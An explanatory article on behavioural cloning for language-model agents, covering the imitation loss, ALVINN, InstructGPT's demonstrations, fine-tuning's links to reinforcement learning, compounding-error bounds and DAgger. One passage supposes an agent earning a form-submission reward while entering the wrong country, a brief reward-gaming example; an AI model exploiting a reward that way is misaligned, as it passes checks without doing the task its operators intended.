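# Behavioural cloning: training language model agents by imitating demonstrations

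## Learning to act by copying a demonstrator

Behavioural cloning trains a computer system to act by copying a demonstrator. Someone who can already do a task performs it while a program records the situation they face and what they do at each moment. A learning algorithm then adjusts the system until it predicts the same choices in the same situations. Engineers have used the method since around 1990 to steer vehicles, fly simulated aircraft and move robot arms. AI companies now use it to train language models to answer questions and operate software. The method is a form of imitation learning, and *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) describes behavioural cloning as the most widely used way of learning from a fixed set of recordings.

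### A web form in five steps

A clerk has to enter a new customer in a web form. The instruction gives a name, Ana Silva, and a country, Portugal. The clerk clicks on the name field, types the name, opens the country menu, chooses Portugal and presses Submit.

Each of those five things is an action. The clerk chooses each action based on the state, which consists of the instruction, the page as it currently looks, and any earlier steps worth remembering. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. When the page is still empty, the clerk's policy might give a probability of 0.95 to clicking the name field and divide the rest between the country menu and a few mistaken actions. The whole record, from the first state to the last click, is a trajectory, and the number of steps in it is the horizon. A demonstration is a trajectory that someone produces for a learner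 to copy.

The horizon here is five because typing the name counts as one action. If each character were recorded as a separate action, the horizon would be thirteen, even though the clerk's behaviour would be the same.

The term "state" is also a simplification. Strictly, the state includes everything that affects what happens next, and an agent may see only part of it. For instance, the website might already have a customer called Ana Silva on file without showing this on the page. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, treats whatever the agent receives as the state and accepts that performance may suffer when something important is missing. Most work on language models does the same.

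The last term is reward, a number that scores what happens at a step. The sum of the rewards over a trajectory measures how well the attempt went. For the form, a sensible reward would be 1 at the end if the customer database holds the right name and country, and 0 otherwise. The clerk's recording shows only what the clerk did and contains no rewards.

### From language model to agent

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word, piece of a word or punctuation mark) that could come next. To generate text, a program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model is therefore already a policy, with the text so far as the state and the next token as the action.

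A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program reads some of that text as a command, such as a click or a search, carries it out and adds the result to the model's input. The model's next choice then depends on what the last one did. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) reported that Hannah Moran of the AI company Anthropic defined agents as "models using tools in a loop" at a workshop in May 2025. Willison later settled on a version that adds "to achieve a goal". Given the clerk's job, such an agent would receive the instruction and a screenshot, output a click on the name field, receive a new screenshot, and continue until the form was submitted.

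### What the training minimises

To clone the clerk, one first cuts the recorded trajectories into separate pairs, each holding a state s and the action a that the clerk took in it. Write M for the number of pairs and θ for the policy's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Behavioural cloning looks for the θ that makes the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

L(θ) = −(1/M) · Σⱼ log π(aⱼ | sⱼ, θ)

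Here π(a | s, θ) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the clerk's action, averaged over all the state-action pairs in the recording.

Santana derives the formula by asking how likely the recorded actions would be if the policy had chosen them. The derivation treats the pairs as independent, so this likelihood is a product of M probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, which is easier for a computer to handle and has its maximum in the same place. Flipping the sign turns that maximum into a minimum. Consecutive steps of one trajectory aren't independent, though, and training in small shuffled batches reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

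The loss falls most in states where the policy had given the demonstrator's action a very low probability. Suppose there are three pairs, and the policy gives the clerk's actions probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.01. The negative natural logarithms are about 0.11, 0.69 and 4.61, and the loss is their average, 1.80. Raising the lowest probability from 0.01 to 0.1 reduces the loss by 0.77, to 1.03, while raising the highest from 0.9 to 0.99 reduces it by only 0.03.

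The demonstrator does not have to be consistent. If the clerk moves to the next field with the Tab key 70% of the time and with the mouse 30% of the time, the policy with the lowest loss uses them in the same proportions. The loss formula does not distinguish good habits from bad ones.

Some actions are quantities rather than items on a list, such as a steering angle or the coordinates of a click. For these, *Ratatouille* (Han, Vanniasinghe and colleagues, 2025), a paper on robots that move among people, gives the other standard loss, the squared distance between the predicted action and the recorded one. This loss can fail when demonstrators do the same task in different ways. Suppose a long page has Submit buttons at the top and bottom, and clerks use both. The single prediction with the smallest squared error is the average of the two positions, in the blank middle of the page. *Physical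 AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes the same problem with a cup that people pick up sometimes by the handle and sometimes by the rim. A policy that outputs probabilities over distinct options can assign probability to both.

The loss does not include reward, so it does not account for how much harm a departure from the demonstration does. Choosing Spain instead of Portugal spoils the customer's record, while pressing Tab instead of clicking does no harm, but training penalises both equally whenever they take the same probability away from the clerk's own action. The loss is a proxy for success in imitation, which Foster and colleagues define as doing nearly as well as the demonstrator on a reward function the learner never observes.

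The loss is also averaged over states that the demonstrator reached. Once the policy acts on its own, its mistakes can lead it to other states, so a low loss does not guarantee that it will finish its tasks. *Physical AI* describes a comparison of six algorithms that learn from fixed recordings, on five simulated and three real robot tasks. In that comparison, a low loss on held-out demonstrations did not reliably mean that the robot succeeded.

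### Other ways of learning to act

In reinforcement learning, the agent fills in the form itself many times, and the algorithm makes the actions in well-rewarded attempts more probable. Formally, it maximises the expected total reward over the policy's own trajectories, whereas cloning averages over trajectories that somebody else produced. The agent can therefore discover a method that no demonstrator showed it, and it practises in the states it actually reaches. However, it needs a great deal of trial and error. If a form has twenty fields and only a perfect entry earns a reward, an untrained agent may never receive one. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists rare and delayed rewards among the method's main difficulties, along with the number of attempts it needs.

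Inverse reinforcement learning uses demonstrations to infer the demonstrator's goal. It looks for a reward function that would explain the recorded behaviour, then finds a policy that maximises it. Given recordings of enough clerks filling in enough forms, it might infer that the entries have to match the instruction and that the order of the fields doesn't matter. This would help if the website changed its layout. Cloning can run on the recordings alone, but the final step of inverse reinforcement learning is ordinary reinforcement learning, so the agent normally needs an environment to practise in, as *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), a thesis on learning from limited data, points out.

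In interactive imitation, the demonstrator stays available during training. The learner acts, and the demonstrator supplies the right action for the states the learner reaches. DAgger is the standard algorithm of this type. In some variants the learner asks for help only when it is in an unfamiliar state or likely to fail, and in others a human watches and takes over the controls. All of these methods take up the demonstrator's time. Foster and colleagues give that demand, or the impossibility of getting an expert to answer, as a reason why learning from fixed recordings still dominates in practice.

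Developers can also combine the methods by training a policy with behavioural cloning first and then improving it with reinforcement learning. Starting with cloning lets the policy skip the stage at which it never earns a reward.

### Why copy at all

Designers train agents to copy a demonstrator mostly because showing how to do a task is easier than scoring it. *Physical AI* gives the example of how firmly to grip a wet cup, which people do without thinking but nobody would want to write a formula for. Even filling in an online form is harder to score than it looks. The obvious reward gives 1 whenever the confirmation page appears, but an agent can get that with the wrong country filled in. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* treats this as a general weakness of optimising a written objective, since the optimiser may exploit whatever the designer left out.

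Practice can do damage too. A robot that explores near people may hurt someone, and an agent that explores on a live website would fill the customer database with junk records. Cloning removes the need to explore. Foster and colleagues add that it tends to need less data than reinforcement learning and to train more stably. But reinforcement learning may be the better choice where a good simulator makes practice safe and cheap, and copying an erratic or unskilled demonstrator may yield a poor policy.

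An older reason for copying a demonstrator comes from work on industrial control. Urbančič and Bratko (1995), in *Vedenjsko kloniranje z metodami strojnega učenja* ("Behavioural cloning with machine learning methods"), observe that operators of fast-moving systems can show others their skill but can hardly describe it. They are unaware of many of their own reactions, so asking them for rules reveals little. The British AI researcher Donald Michie proposed learning the rules from records of the operators' behaviour instead, and named this behavioural cloning.

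### ALVINN and the early clones

The classic early example is ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), a small neural network that steered the Navlab, a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. In *ALVINN* (1988), Dean Pomerleau trained the first version on 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads, each paired with the correct steering direction, rather than on a person's driving. The van then followed a 400-metre path through the campus woods at half a metre per second. Pomerleau already planned to train the network on a human driver, but he expected that examples of accurate driving would not be enough, because the network also had to learn how to return to the middle of the road after a mistake.

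*Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1990) introduced a human driver as the demonstrator. The state was a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels, and the action was one of a range of steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. The network had five hidden units. As a person drove a van at about 4 miles per hour, the algorithm took the current image as the input and the driver's current steering direction as the correct output. After five minutes of this training, the network could drive at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, including on stretches of road that were not in its training data.

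Its loss differed slightly from the one above, but the principle is the same. Pomerleau explains in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991) that the target was a smooth hill of activation centred on the driver's direction, which can be read as a probability distribution over directions.

A competent driver keeps to the middle of the road, so the recording contains no example of a van that has strayed and needs to come back. The network sometimes strayed when it drove by itself, so Pomerleau used software to create the missing examples. It shifted each camera image seven times to the left and seven times to the right, in steps of 25 centimetres, and corrected the steering direction to match. This gave 14 extra examples of a misplaced van for every real one. A long straight stretch caused a different problem, because the network would lose its ability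 to handle bends and learn to always go straight. Pomerleau therefore kept a store of 200 examples and replaced fifteen at a time. He chose the ten that the network already handled best and another five at random, partly to remove examples in which the driver had steered badly.

The shifting trick works on roads because one can compute both what the camera would have seen from a metre to the left and which way to steer from there. The same can't be done for a half-completed form with an error in it. Later researchers therefore treated the build-up of mistakes, or compounding error, as a problem in its own right and developed methods such as DAgger to reduce it.

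ALVINN had another problem on a dirt road with a ditch along its right side. The network drove well in one direction but swerved from side to side on the way back. Pomerleau inspected the hidden units and found that the network had learned to steer mainly by the ditch, which was on the left on the return trip. The road and the ditch had predicted the steering equally well in the driver's recordings, so training on them did not favour the road over the ditch.

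Clones of pilots had similar weaknesses. Bain and Sammut (2001), in *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning*, describe a 1992 experiment in which three people each flew the same flight plan 30 times in a simulator, from take-off to landing, producing a log of about 90,000 control events. A program that learns decision trees turned each person's log into an autopilot. The autopilots flew the plan, often more smoothly than the pilots, because the program had pruned away many of the pilots' stray movements. One take-off rule was roughly to pull back on the stick if the plane is moving and its nose is still low, with no reference to getting airborne. Bain and Sammut attribute the clones' brittleness to this lack of any representation of goals. In a situation outside the recorded experience, a clone could fail entirely because it could not work out which action would still serve the purpose.

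## Why fine-tuning on written examples is behavioural cloning

Supervised fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained language model on example outputs. A developer collects prompts, a person or another model writes a good answer to each, and training raises the probability that the model gives to those answers. Developers use it to turn a model that only continues text into one that answers questions or operates tools. Writing an answer out as a trajectory shows that the loss is the same as when a model learns to drive from recordings of a driver.

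### An answer as a trajectory

A language model's actions are tokens, its state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and its environment only appends each new token. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, call this the autoregressive Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of a task as states, actions and rules for moving between states, and "autoregressive" means that each token depends on the ones before it. In an example from Sun (2024), *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the action "is" changes the state from "The color of the sky" to "The color of the sky is", and the action "blue" then completes the sentence. The special marker that ends a text is also an action, so the policy determines when the text ends.

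Let x be a prompt and y an answer made of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on. The model's probability for the whole answer is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, each one given the text before it. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum:

−log π(y | x, θ) = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁, θ)

Fine-tuning minimises the left side, summed or averaged over the examples. In each term on the right, the text after the bar is a state and yₜ is the demonstrator's action in that state, so the term has the form −log π(a | s, θ), which is the behavioural cloning loss for one state-action pair.

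Suppose the prompt is "Which country is Lisbon in?" and the demonstrator's answer is "Portugal" followed by the end marker. The model gives "Portugal" a probability of 0.5 and gives the end marker a probability of 0.8 after it. The whole answer therefore has a probability of 0.4, and its loss, the negative natural logarithm of 0.4, is 0.916. Behavioural cloning treats the answer as two state-action pairs with losses of 0.693 and 0.223, which also add up to 0.916.

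Dividing by the number of pairs gives 0.458, and on a fixed dataset this doesn't change which θ is best. The best θ can change if the developer first averages each answer over its own length, because a token in a thousand-token answer then counts for a hundredth as much as a token in a ten-token answer.

The 0.8 is the probability that the model stops after the demonstrator's word. The model may also have given "Spain" a probability of 0.3, but its training data has no examples of what to do after writing "Spain". Similarly, ALVINN's driver never strayed from the middle of the road, so the demonstrations had no examples of steering back to it.

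Rohatgi and colleagues conclude that next-token prediction is a special case of behavioural cloning. It is a special case because the environment is simple and each state contains the full history of the trajectory. It also uses the logarithmic loss, which is one of several possible losses for cloning. Foster and colleagues note that the most basic version of cloning counts the states in which the policy's action differs from the expert's, although practitioners widely use the logarithmic loss.

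The other difference is that fine-tuning a language model starts from pretrained parameters. The model already writes fluent text, so the demonstrations only have to shift the probabilities of things it can already do. ALVINN started from random parameters, and *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) describes behavioural cloning in its robot-control experiments as fine-tuning from random parameters.

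### Agents, and text that the agent did not write

An agent's trajectory contains text from two sources. In the web form task, the model writes its turns and the website returns pages. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) treats each whole turn as one action, including any reasoning and tool calls. The state is then the initial prompt, all earlier turns and everything the tools returned.

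The loss is the same whether we treat each token or each turn as an action, because the log-probability of a turn is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Only the horizon changes. If there are five turns of forty tokens each, switching from tokens to turns reduces it from 200 to 5.

Developers have to keep the website's text out of the loss. Each state in a trajectory is the beginning of the next one, so developers can efficiently feed the model the entire trajectory in a single pass and compute a loss at every position. A loss mask then multiplies each token's loss by 1 if the demonstrator wrote the token and by 0 if it came from the instruction or a tool. Li and colleagues use such a mask, which gives the same gradient as training on each turn separately. The model still reads the masked text as part of the state.

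Without the mask, the model would also learn to predict the website's replies, which are not part of the clerk's policy and could easily dominate the loss. If a click takes 20 tokens to write and the returned page has 2,000, 99% of the tokens in the loss come from the page.

### The demonstrations behind InstructGPT

OpenAI's InstructGPT is the best-known early example of cloning as a stage in building an assistant. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors using a screening test and had them write the answers the model should give. The dataset had about 13,000 training prompts. OpenAI then fine-tuned GPT-3 on the answers, a step the paper calls training "a supervised policy".

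Many of the prompts came from customers trying earlier versions of the model on OpenAI's website. The first version had no such customers, so the contractors also wrote prompts. Some were arbitrary tasks, some were instructions with several worked examples, and some were based on uses people had named when applying for access. When a prompt came from a customer, it set the start of the trajectory, and a contractor chose every token after that.

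The source of the demonstrations affected the results. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of public language tasks with instructions. On customers' prompts, these models did slightly worse than the model trained on the contractors' demonstrations, even though all of them learned from example outputs through supervised training. However, the raters came from the same team of contractors that wrote those demonstrations.

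In two further stages, OpenAI trained a reward model to predict how the contractors ranked the models' outputs, then used reinforcement learning to raise the predicted reward. Only the demonstration stage is behavioural cloning. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the whole procedure fits the model to the preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers. In the demonstration stage, this follows directly from the loss, which is lowest when the model writes just as the contractors do.

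### Whose states, whose actions, what weight?

Many other ways of training a language model also raise the log-probability of chosen tokens, and it isn't always obvious which of them count as cloning. Li and colleagues compare several by writing each one as the maximisation of a single expression:

E[ w(s, a) · log π(a | s, θ) ]

An optional penalty can keep the policy from changing too much. Methods differ in where the states s and action labels a come from, and in what weight w each pair receives. The algorithm treats all three as fixed during an update. The table below follows Li and colleagues for supervised fine-tuning, DAgger, on-policy distillation and policy-gradient reinforcement learning, and extends their comparison to the other methods.

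| Method | Whose states? | Whose action labels? | What weight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The authors of the text | The same authors | 1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | The demonstrator | The demonstrator | 1 |
| Training on a stronger model's outputs | The stronger model | The stronger model | 1 |
| Rejection sampling from a teacher | The teacher | The teacher | 1 if the attempt passes, otherwise 0 |
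| Rejection sampling from the model itself | The model before the update | The model before the update | 1 if the attempt passes, otherwise 0 |
| DAgger | A mixture of model and teacher | The teacher | 1 |
| On-policy distillation | The model | The model | log of teacher's probability minus log of model's |
| Policy-gradient reinforcement learning | The model | The model | How much better the action did than expected |

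Behavioural cloning in the strict sense takes both states and labels from a demonstrator and weights all the pairs equally. Pretraining meets this definition, with everyone whose writing is in the training data as the demonstrator. However, as Ouyang and colleagues point out, predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. For example, a question on the web may well come from an exam paper, where the author followed it with another question rather than an answer.

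Training on a stronger model's outputs is also behavioural cloning, because the loss doesn't require the demonstrator to be human. A few demonstrations can have a large effect. Qin and Springenberg report that plain fine-tuning on about 1,000 worked solutions written by a stronger model raised an open 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 from 26.7% to 56.7%. AIME 2024 is a set of problems from an American school mathematics competition.

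Rejection sampling keeps only the attempts that pass a check. Li and colleagues regard training on a teacher model's filtered attempts as ordinary fine-tuning on a smaller dataset. For their fine-tuned baseline, a teacher attempted 2,338 programming tasks, and they kept the 684 trajectories whose final code passed the tests. The student then copies the teacher's policy on successful attempts.

Fine-tuning is less clearly behavioural cloning if the model made the attempts itself. At the first update, the gradient is exactly that of policy-gradient reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing. If training continues on the same batch, the model moves away from the policy that produced the attempts, and the procedure becomes cloning of a filtered version of that policy. Whether to call this imitation or reinforcement learning depends on how often the developer collects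 new attempts.

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and a teacher model scores each token. Suppose the student gave a token a probability of 0.5. If the teacher gives it 0.9, the token's weight is log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59, and training makes it more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.1, the weight is about −1.61, and training makes it less likely. Because the student supplies both the states and the actions, this isn't behavioural cloning, even though the student ends up resembling the teacher. DAgger also visits the student's states, but it trains the student on the actions the teacher chooses there. DAgger can therefore use a teacher when only its text is available, whereas on-policy distillation needs the teacher's probabilities.

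Policy-gradient reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt but no teacher. The weight it gives an attempt can be negative, so it can learn from a failed attempt by making it less likely. Cloning lowers the probability of an action only as a side effect of raising the probability of another.

These labels aren't unique, because a change in the source of the data can be offset by a change in the weight. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) rewrites fine-tuning as if the model had produced the data itself. The reward is 1 when the model writes exactly the demonstrator's answer and 0 otherwise, with an extra weight of one divided by the model's probability for that answer. In the Lisbon example, the model has a probability of 0.4 of writing "Portugal" and stopping, so the extra weight is 2.5 and the product of the two is 1. An answer with a probability of 0.001 gets a weight of 1,000.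 The paper identifies this weight as a key reason why fine-tuned models generalise less well than models trained with reinforcement learning. Its remedy, dynamic fine-tuning, cancels the weight by multiplying each term of the loss by the model's probability.

The large weights are partly an artefact of the rewriting. Actual fine-tuning takes the answer from the dataset instead of sampling until the model produces it, so no rare event with an enormous weight occurs. Cancelling the weight also has mixed results. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025) compared dynamic fine-tuning with ordinary fine-tuning on 10,000 training examples. In mathematics, dynamic fine-tuning averaged 27.8%, against 16.7% for ordinary fine-tuning. On medical questions it scored 29.2%, against 33.4% for ordinary fine-tuning and 31.4% with no fine-tuning. However, the two subjects involved different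 base models, and with 100,000 examples dynamic fine-tuning did better than ordinary fine-tuning in medicine too. An answer to which the model gives a low probability may be a fact it doesn't know yet, in which case reducing the answer's weight would make the model learn the fact more slowly.

### Fine-tuning on filtered examples as a bound on expected reward

Qin and Springenberg connect fine-tuning with reinforcement learning differently, by showing that fine-tuning on successful attempts maximises a lower bound on the expected reward. They note that the underlying inequality has been familiar in reinforcement learning for decades, but consider it neglected in work on language models.

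The derivation is short. Let τ be a trajectory, with a reward R(τ) of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Some reference policy, which may be a person or a model, produced the attempts. Write b(τ) for its probability of producing τ, and p(τ | θ) for the probability under the policy in training. The aim of reinforcement learning is to maximise J(θ), the expected reward of the policy in training. Qin and Springenberg assume that the reference policy could have produced any trajectory that the new policy can. One can then compute J from the reference policy's attempts by reweighting them:

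J(θ) = E_b[ (p(τ | θ) / b(τ)) · R(τ) ]

For any positive number u, u ≥ 1 + log u, with equality only at u = 1. Putting the ratio p/b in place of u gives:

J(θ) ≥ E_b[ R(τ) · log p(τ | θ) ] + C, where C = E_b[ R(τ) · (1 − log b(τ)) ]

C does not contain θ, so we can ignore it during training. The remaining term multiplies failed attempts by zero, so it equals the average of log p(τ | θ) over the successful attempts, times the reference policy's success rate. For an agent, log p(τ | θ) also includes the probabilities of the tools' replies, but these don't depend on θ, so we can ignore them too, which is another justification for the loss mask. Minimising the fine-tuning loss on the successful attempts therefore maximises the right-hand side.

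If training starts from the reference policy, every ratio is initially 1 and the bound equals J. Raising the bound from there raises J by at least as much. So if the model can represent the best solution and there is enough data, fine-tuning on successes can't do worse than the reference policy. It can still fall short of the best policy, because the bound becomes looser as the trained policy moves away from the reference policy.

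Qin and Springenberg illustrate this with two levers. The left lever gives a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, and the right lever always gives 1. A reference policy that picks at random averages 0.75. Keeping only its successes removes the left lever's failures, which are the evidence that it is the worse choice. Pulls of the right lever are twice as common as pulls of the left among the successes, so the fine-tuned policy pulls right two thirds of the time and averages 5/6, or about 0.83. The bound for that policy is 0.79. Always pulling right would average 1, but the bound for that policy is minus infinity, because it gives zero probability to the successful left pulls still in the data.

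C matters for interpreting the bound but not for training. Zhu and colleagues omit it and state that J(θ) is at least the success rate times the average log-probability. That version holds trivially for every policy, because the probability of a text is never above 1 and so its logarithm is never above 0.

To tighten the bound, Qin and Springenberg give each successful example a further weight that grows as the example becomes more likely under the policy being trained. In the lever problem, this recovers the policy of always pulling right. On the 1,000 worked solutions, the weighting raised the AIME 2024 score from 56.7% to 66.7%, a gain of three problems on a test of only 30. Qin and Springenberg had no access to the probabilities of the model that wrote the solutions, so they used those of their own starting model, and the experiment follows the derivation only approximately.

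The bound explains why it helps to check demonstrations and discard failures before copying them, even when data is scarce. It gives little information about unfiltered demonstrations. If every recorded attempt counts as a success, the demonstrator succeeds every time by definition, and the "reward" measures only whether the demonstrator might have made a given attempt.

### Fine-tuning as inverse reinforcement learning

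Sun starts from the distribution of the demonstrator's answers and asks how a policy might match it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · log(P(y)/Q(y)), is a common measure of the mismatch between two distributions P and Q. It is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. With the demonstrator as P and the model as Q, the divergence equals the expected fine-tuning loss minus a quantity that depends only on the demonstrator. The same models therefore minimise both, as *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) also states.

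Swapping P and Q gives a different objective, the reverse divergence. Suppose the demonstrator gives answers A and B half the time each and never gives C, while a limited model can only either spread its probability evenly over all three or always answer A. Fine-tuning selects the even spread, whose divergence is log(1.5), or about 0.41, because the divergence is infinite for a model that never answers B. Minimising the reverse divergence selects always answering A, with a value of about 0.69, because the reverse divergence is infinite for a model that puts any probability on C. If the model could reproduce the demonstrator exactly, both objectives would lead to the same policy. The choice between them matters under misspecification, when no setting of the parameters reproduces the demonstrator. A fine-tuned model may then produce answers that no demonstrator would give, because fine-tuning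 pushes it to cover every answer the demonstrators did give.

Minimising the reverse divergence requires knowing how likely the demonstrator was to write what the model has just written, and the recordings don't contain that information. The usual solution is to train a classifier to tell the model's outputs from the demonstrator's, then use its score as the reward for reinforcement learning. Learning a reward this way is inverse reinforcement learning, and Sun treats fine-tuning as the member of the family that doesn't need the classifier. Sun also derives a variant that matches the state-action pairs the policy visits. This variant is fine-tuning with larger weights on earlier tokens, which Sun interprets as a way of limiting compounding error.

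*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, adopts Sun's account and describes fine-tuning and reward modelling as two cases of minimising a divergence. But calling fine-tuning inverse reinforcement learning requires a broad definition of the term. *Why do we need RLHF?*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, applies the term to methods that search for a reward function under which the learned policy is optimal. Fine-tuning doesn't meet this definition because it never estimates a reward. The mathematics is the same under both definitions, and it is useful in practice because it shows what a developer could change while keeping the same demonstrations.

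### Where text differs from driving

Fine-tuning on written examples uses exactly the same loss as behavioural cloning, but results about robots and vehicles don't automatically carry over to text. Appending a token always has the same known result, whereas a van may skid or meet a gust of wind. A developer can therefore let a model generate as many trajectories as needed without an environment or any risk of damage, which makes on-policy methods comparatively easy to apply to language.

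A language model can also read its own earlier output. ALVINN received a single camera image, with no record of how the van had reached its position. A model that has written "Spain" can still read the question and its own answer, so it can go on to write "sorry, Portugal". Human writing includes examples of this kind of self-correction. *Why do we need RLHF?* cites work suggesting that it keeps language models from drifting as badly as robots do. The essay adds that language models tend to fall into loops of repeated phrases instead, and that researchers disagree about the cause.

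The recordings differ too, because a pilot's log lists the control movements in the order the pilot made them, while a dataset of written answers contains only the finished text. A contractor writing an answer may start with the last sentence, delete a paragraph and look something up. Reading the answer from left to right as a series of decisions therefore gives a trajectory that the contractor never followed. The model has to produce the same text in one pass, without revising it.

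Agents that use tools are closer to the van, because a website's responses are not known in advance and can vary. An agent that submits a form with the wrong country can acknowledge the mistake in its later output, but that does not remove the wrong record from the database.

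## How small mistakes add up over a long task

Suppose a cloned policy picks a different action from the demonstrator at one step in a hundred. Over a 50-step task, it can lose as little as half a step of work on average or as much as eleven steps, depending on whether it can recover from a mistake. The first proofs suggested that cloning does badly on long tasks. Later proofs showed that task length makes no difference under ideal conditions, and recent work has looked for which of those conditions fail in practice.

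### The quadratic bound

Suppose a deterministic demonstrator always chooses the same action in the same state, and each step of the task carries a penalty between 0 and 1. Let ε be the probability that the clone chooses a different action, averaged over the states in the demonstrator's own trajectories. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that over T steps the clone's expected total penalty can exceed the demonstrator's by an amount that grows with the square of T, up to a bound of εT².

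Until the clone makes its first mistake, it is in states that the demonstrator also reaches, so its error rate there is ε. Adding up the error rates of all T steps gives εT, so the probability that the clone has gone wrong by any given step is at most εT. In the worst case, a clone that has gone wrong incurs the full cost of 1 at every later step. The expected extra cost is then at most εT per step, or εT² over the whole task.

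*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* gives a calculation that makes the growth easier to see. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) supposes that the clone errs with probability ε at each step and is completely lost after its first mistake. The first mistake falls on step t with probability ε(1−ε)ᵗ⁻¹, and it wastes the remaining T−t+1 steps. The expected number of lost steps is therefore:

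Σₜ ε(1−ε)ᵗ⁻¹ · (T−t+1) = T − (1−ε) · (1 − (1−ε)ᵀ) / ε

With ε = 0.01, the clone loses an average of 10.9 steps out of 50 and 37.2 out of 100. If each mistake affected only its own step, the clone would lose εT steps, or 0.5 out of 50.

| Steps in the task | Lost if each mistake costs one step | Lost if no mistake can be undone | Bound εT², capped at T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 10.9 | 25 |
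| 100 | 1 | 37.2 | 100 |
| 200 | 2 | 114.3 | 200 |

For short tasks, the loss is about εT²/2, so doubling the task's length nearly quadruples the loss. The loss grows more slowly for longer tasks because a policy can't lose more steps than the task has.

The loss of a clone that sometimes recovers by luck can still grow quadratically with the length of the task. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example in which a model predicts each item of a sequence from the previous one. The paper's formula for the expected number of mistakes also gives the expected number of steps a switch spends in the wrong position, if it starts in the right one and flips with probability ε at each step. For ε = 0.01, the formula gives 9.4 mistakes in 50 steps and 28.7 in 100.

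T can be shorter than the full length of the job. Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, recommends thinking of it as an effective horizon, which depends on how long one mistake can keep affecting later steps. A clerk who enters 200 customers in a day, at five steps each, takes 1,000 steps, but an error in one form doesn't affect the next, so the effective horizon is still five.

Bagnell also describes a clone that learned to steer in a racing game. A simple linear predictor was good enough to imitate the player's steering, and its error on held-out recordings was close to its training error. The car still failed three or four times a lap, and adding more recordings did not fix this. As with ALVINN, the recordings hardly ever showed the vehicle near the edge of the road.

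### Recoverable mistakes

Ross and colleagues also proved a bound that depends on how much damage a mistake does. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. If a policy has an error rate of ε in the states it reaches on its own, its expected extra cost is at most uTε.

The proof starts with the demonstrator acting at every step, then transfers steps to the policy one at a time, beginning with the first, until the policy takes all T. Each transfer adds to the cost only if the policy and the demonstrator disagree at that step. This happens with probability ε on average and adds at most u, so the T transfers add at most uTε in total.

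When a mistake affects only its own step, u is 1 and the bound is the εT in the table. If the clerk's clone selects Spain instead of Portugal, a competent clerk can reopen the menu and correct the entry, so u is small. But u is large if the clone has already pressed Submit and nobody can edit the record, because the task has then failed. In the worst case u is as large as T, and the bound is again εT².

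This second bound doesn't directly help cloning, because it measures ε in the states the policy visits, while cloning minimises error in the states the demonstrator visited. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) relates the two errors using a number C, the largest factor by which the clone visits any state more often than the demonstrator did. If half-wrong forms make up 1% of the recorded states and 5% of the clone's, C is at least 5. The extra cost of cloning is at most TCuε. But if the demonstrations contain no mistakes, C can be infinite, leaving only the quadratic bound. A clone therefore benefits from mistakes being recoverable mainly when its demonstrations show someone recovering from them.

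### DAgger

One of Ross and Bagnell's first remedies was to train a separate policy for each step. The first policy learns from ordinary demonstrations. It then takes the first step, the demonstrator takes over, and the second policy learns from what the demonstrator does next. Each policy therefore trains on the states it will face, but a task of a thousand steps requires a thousand policies.

Ross and colleagues replaced this with DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which trains a single policy for the whole task:

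1. The demonstrator performs the task several times, and a learning algorithm trains a first policy on the recordings.
2. The current policy performs the task. In some versions, the demonstrator chooses the action at a random fraction of the steps, and this fraction shrinks from round to round.
3. The demonstrator gives the right action for each state that came up. The program records these answers but doesn't carry them out.
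4. The program adds the new state-action pairs to all the earlier ones.
5. The learning algorithm trains a new policy on the whole collection.
6. Steps 2 to 5 repeat for a fixed number of rounds, and the developer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

If the clone selects Spain, for example, the next dataset contains a form with Spain selected, paired with the clerk's instruction to reopen the menu. Keeping the old data stops the policy from forgetting how to handle an ordinary form. Ross and colleagues found that the simplest version, in which the demonstrator acts only in the first round, often works best.

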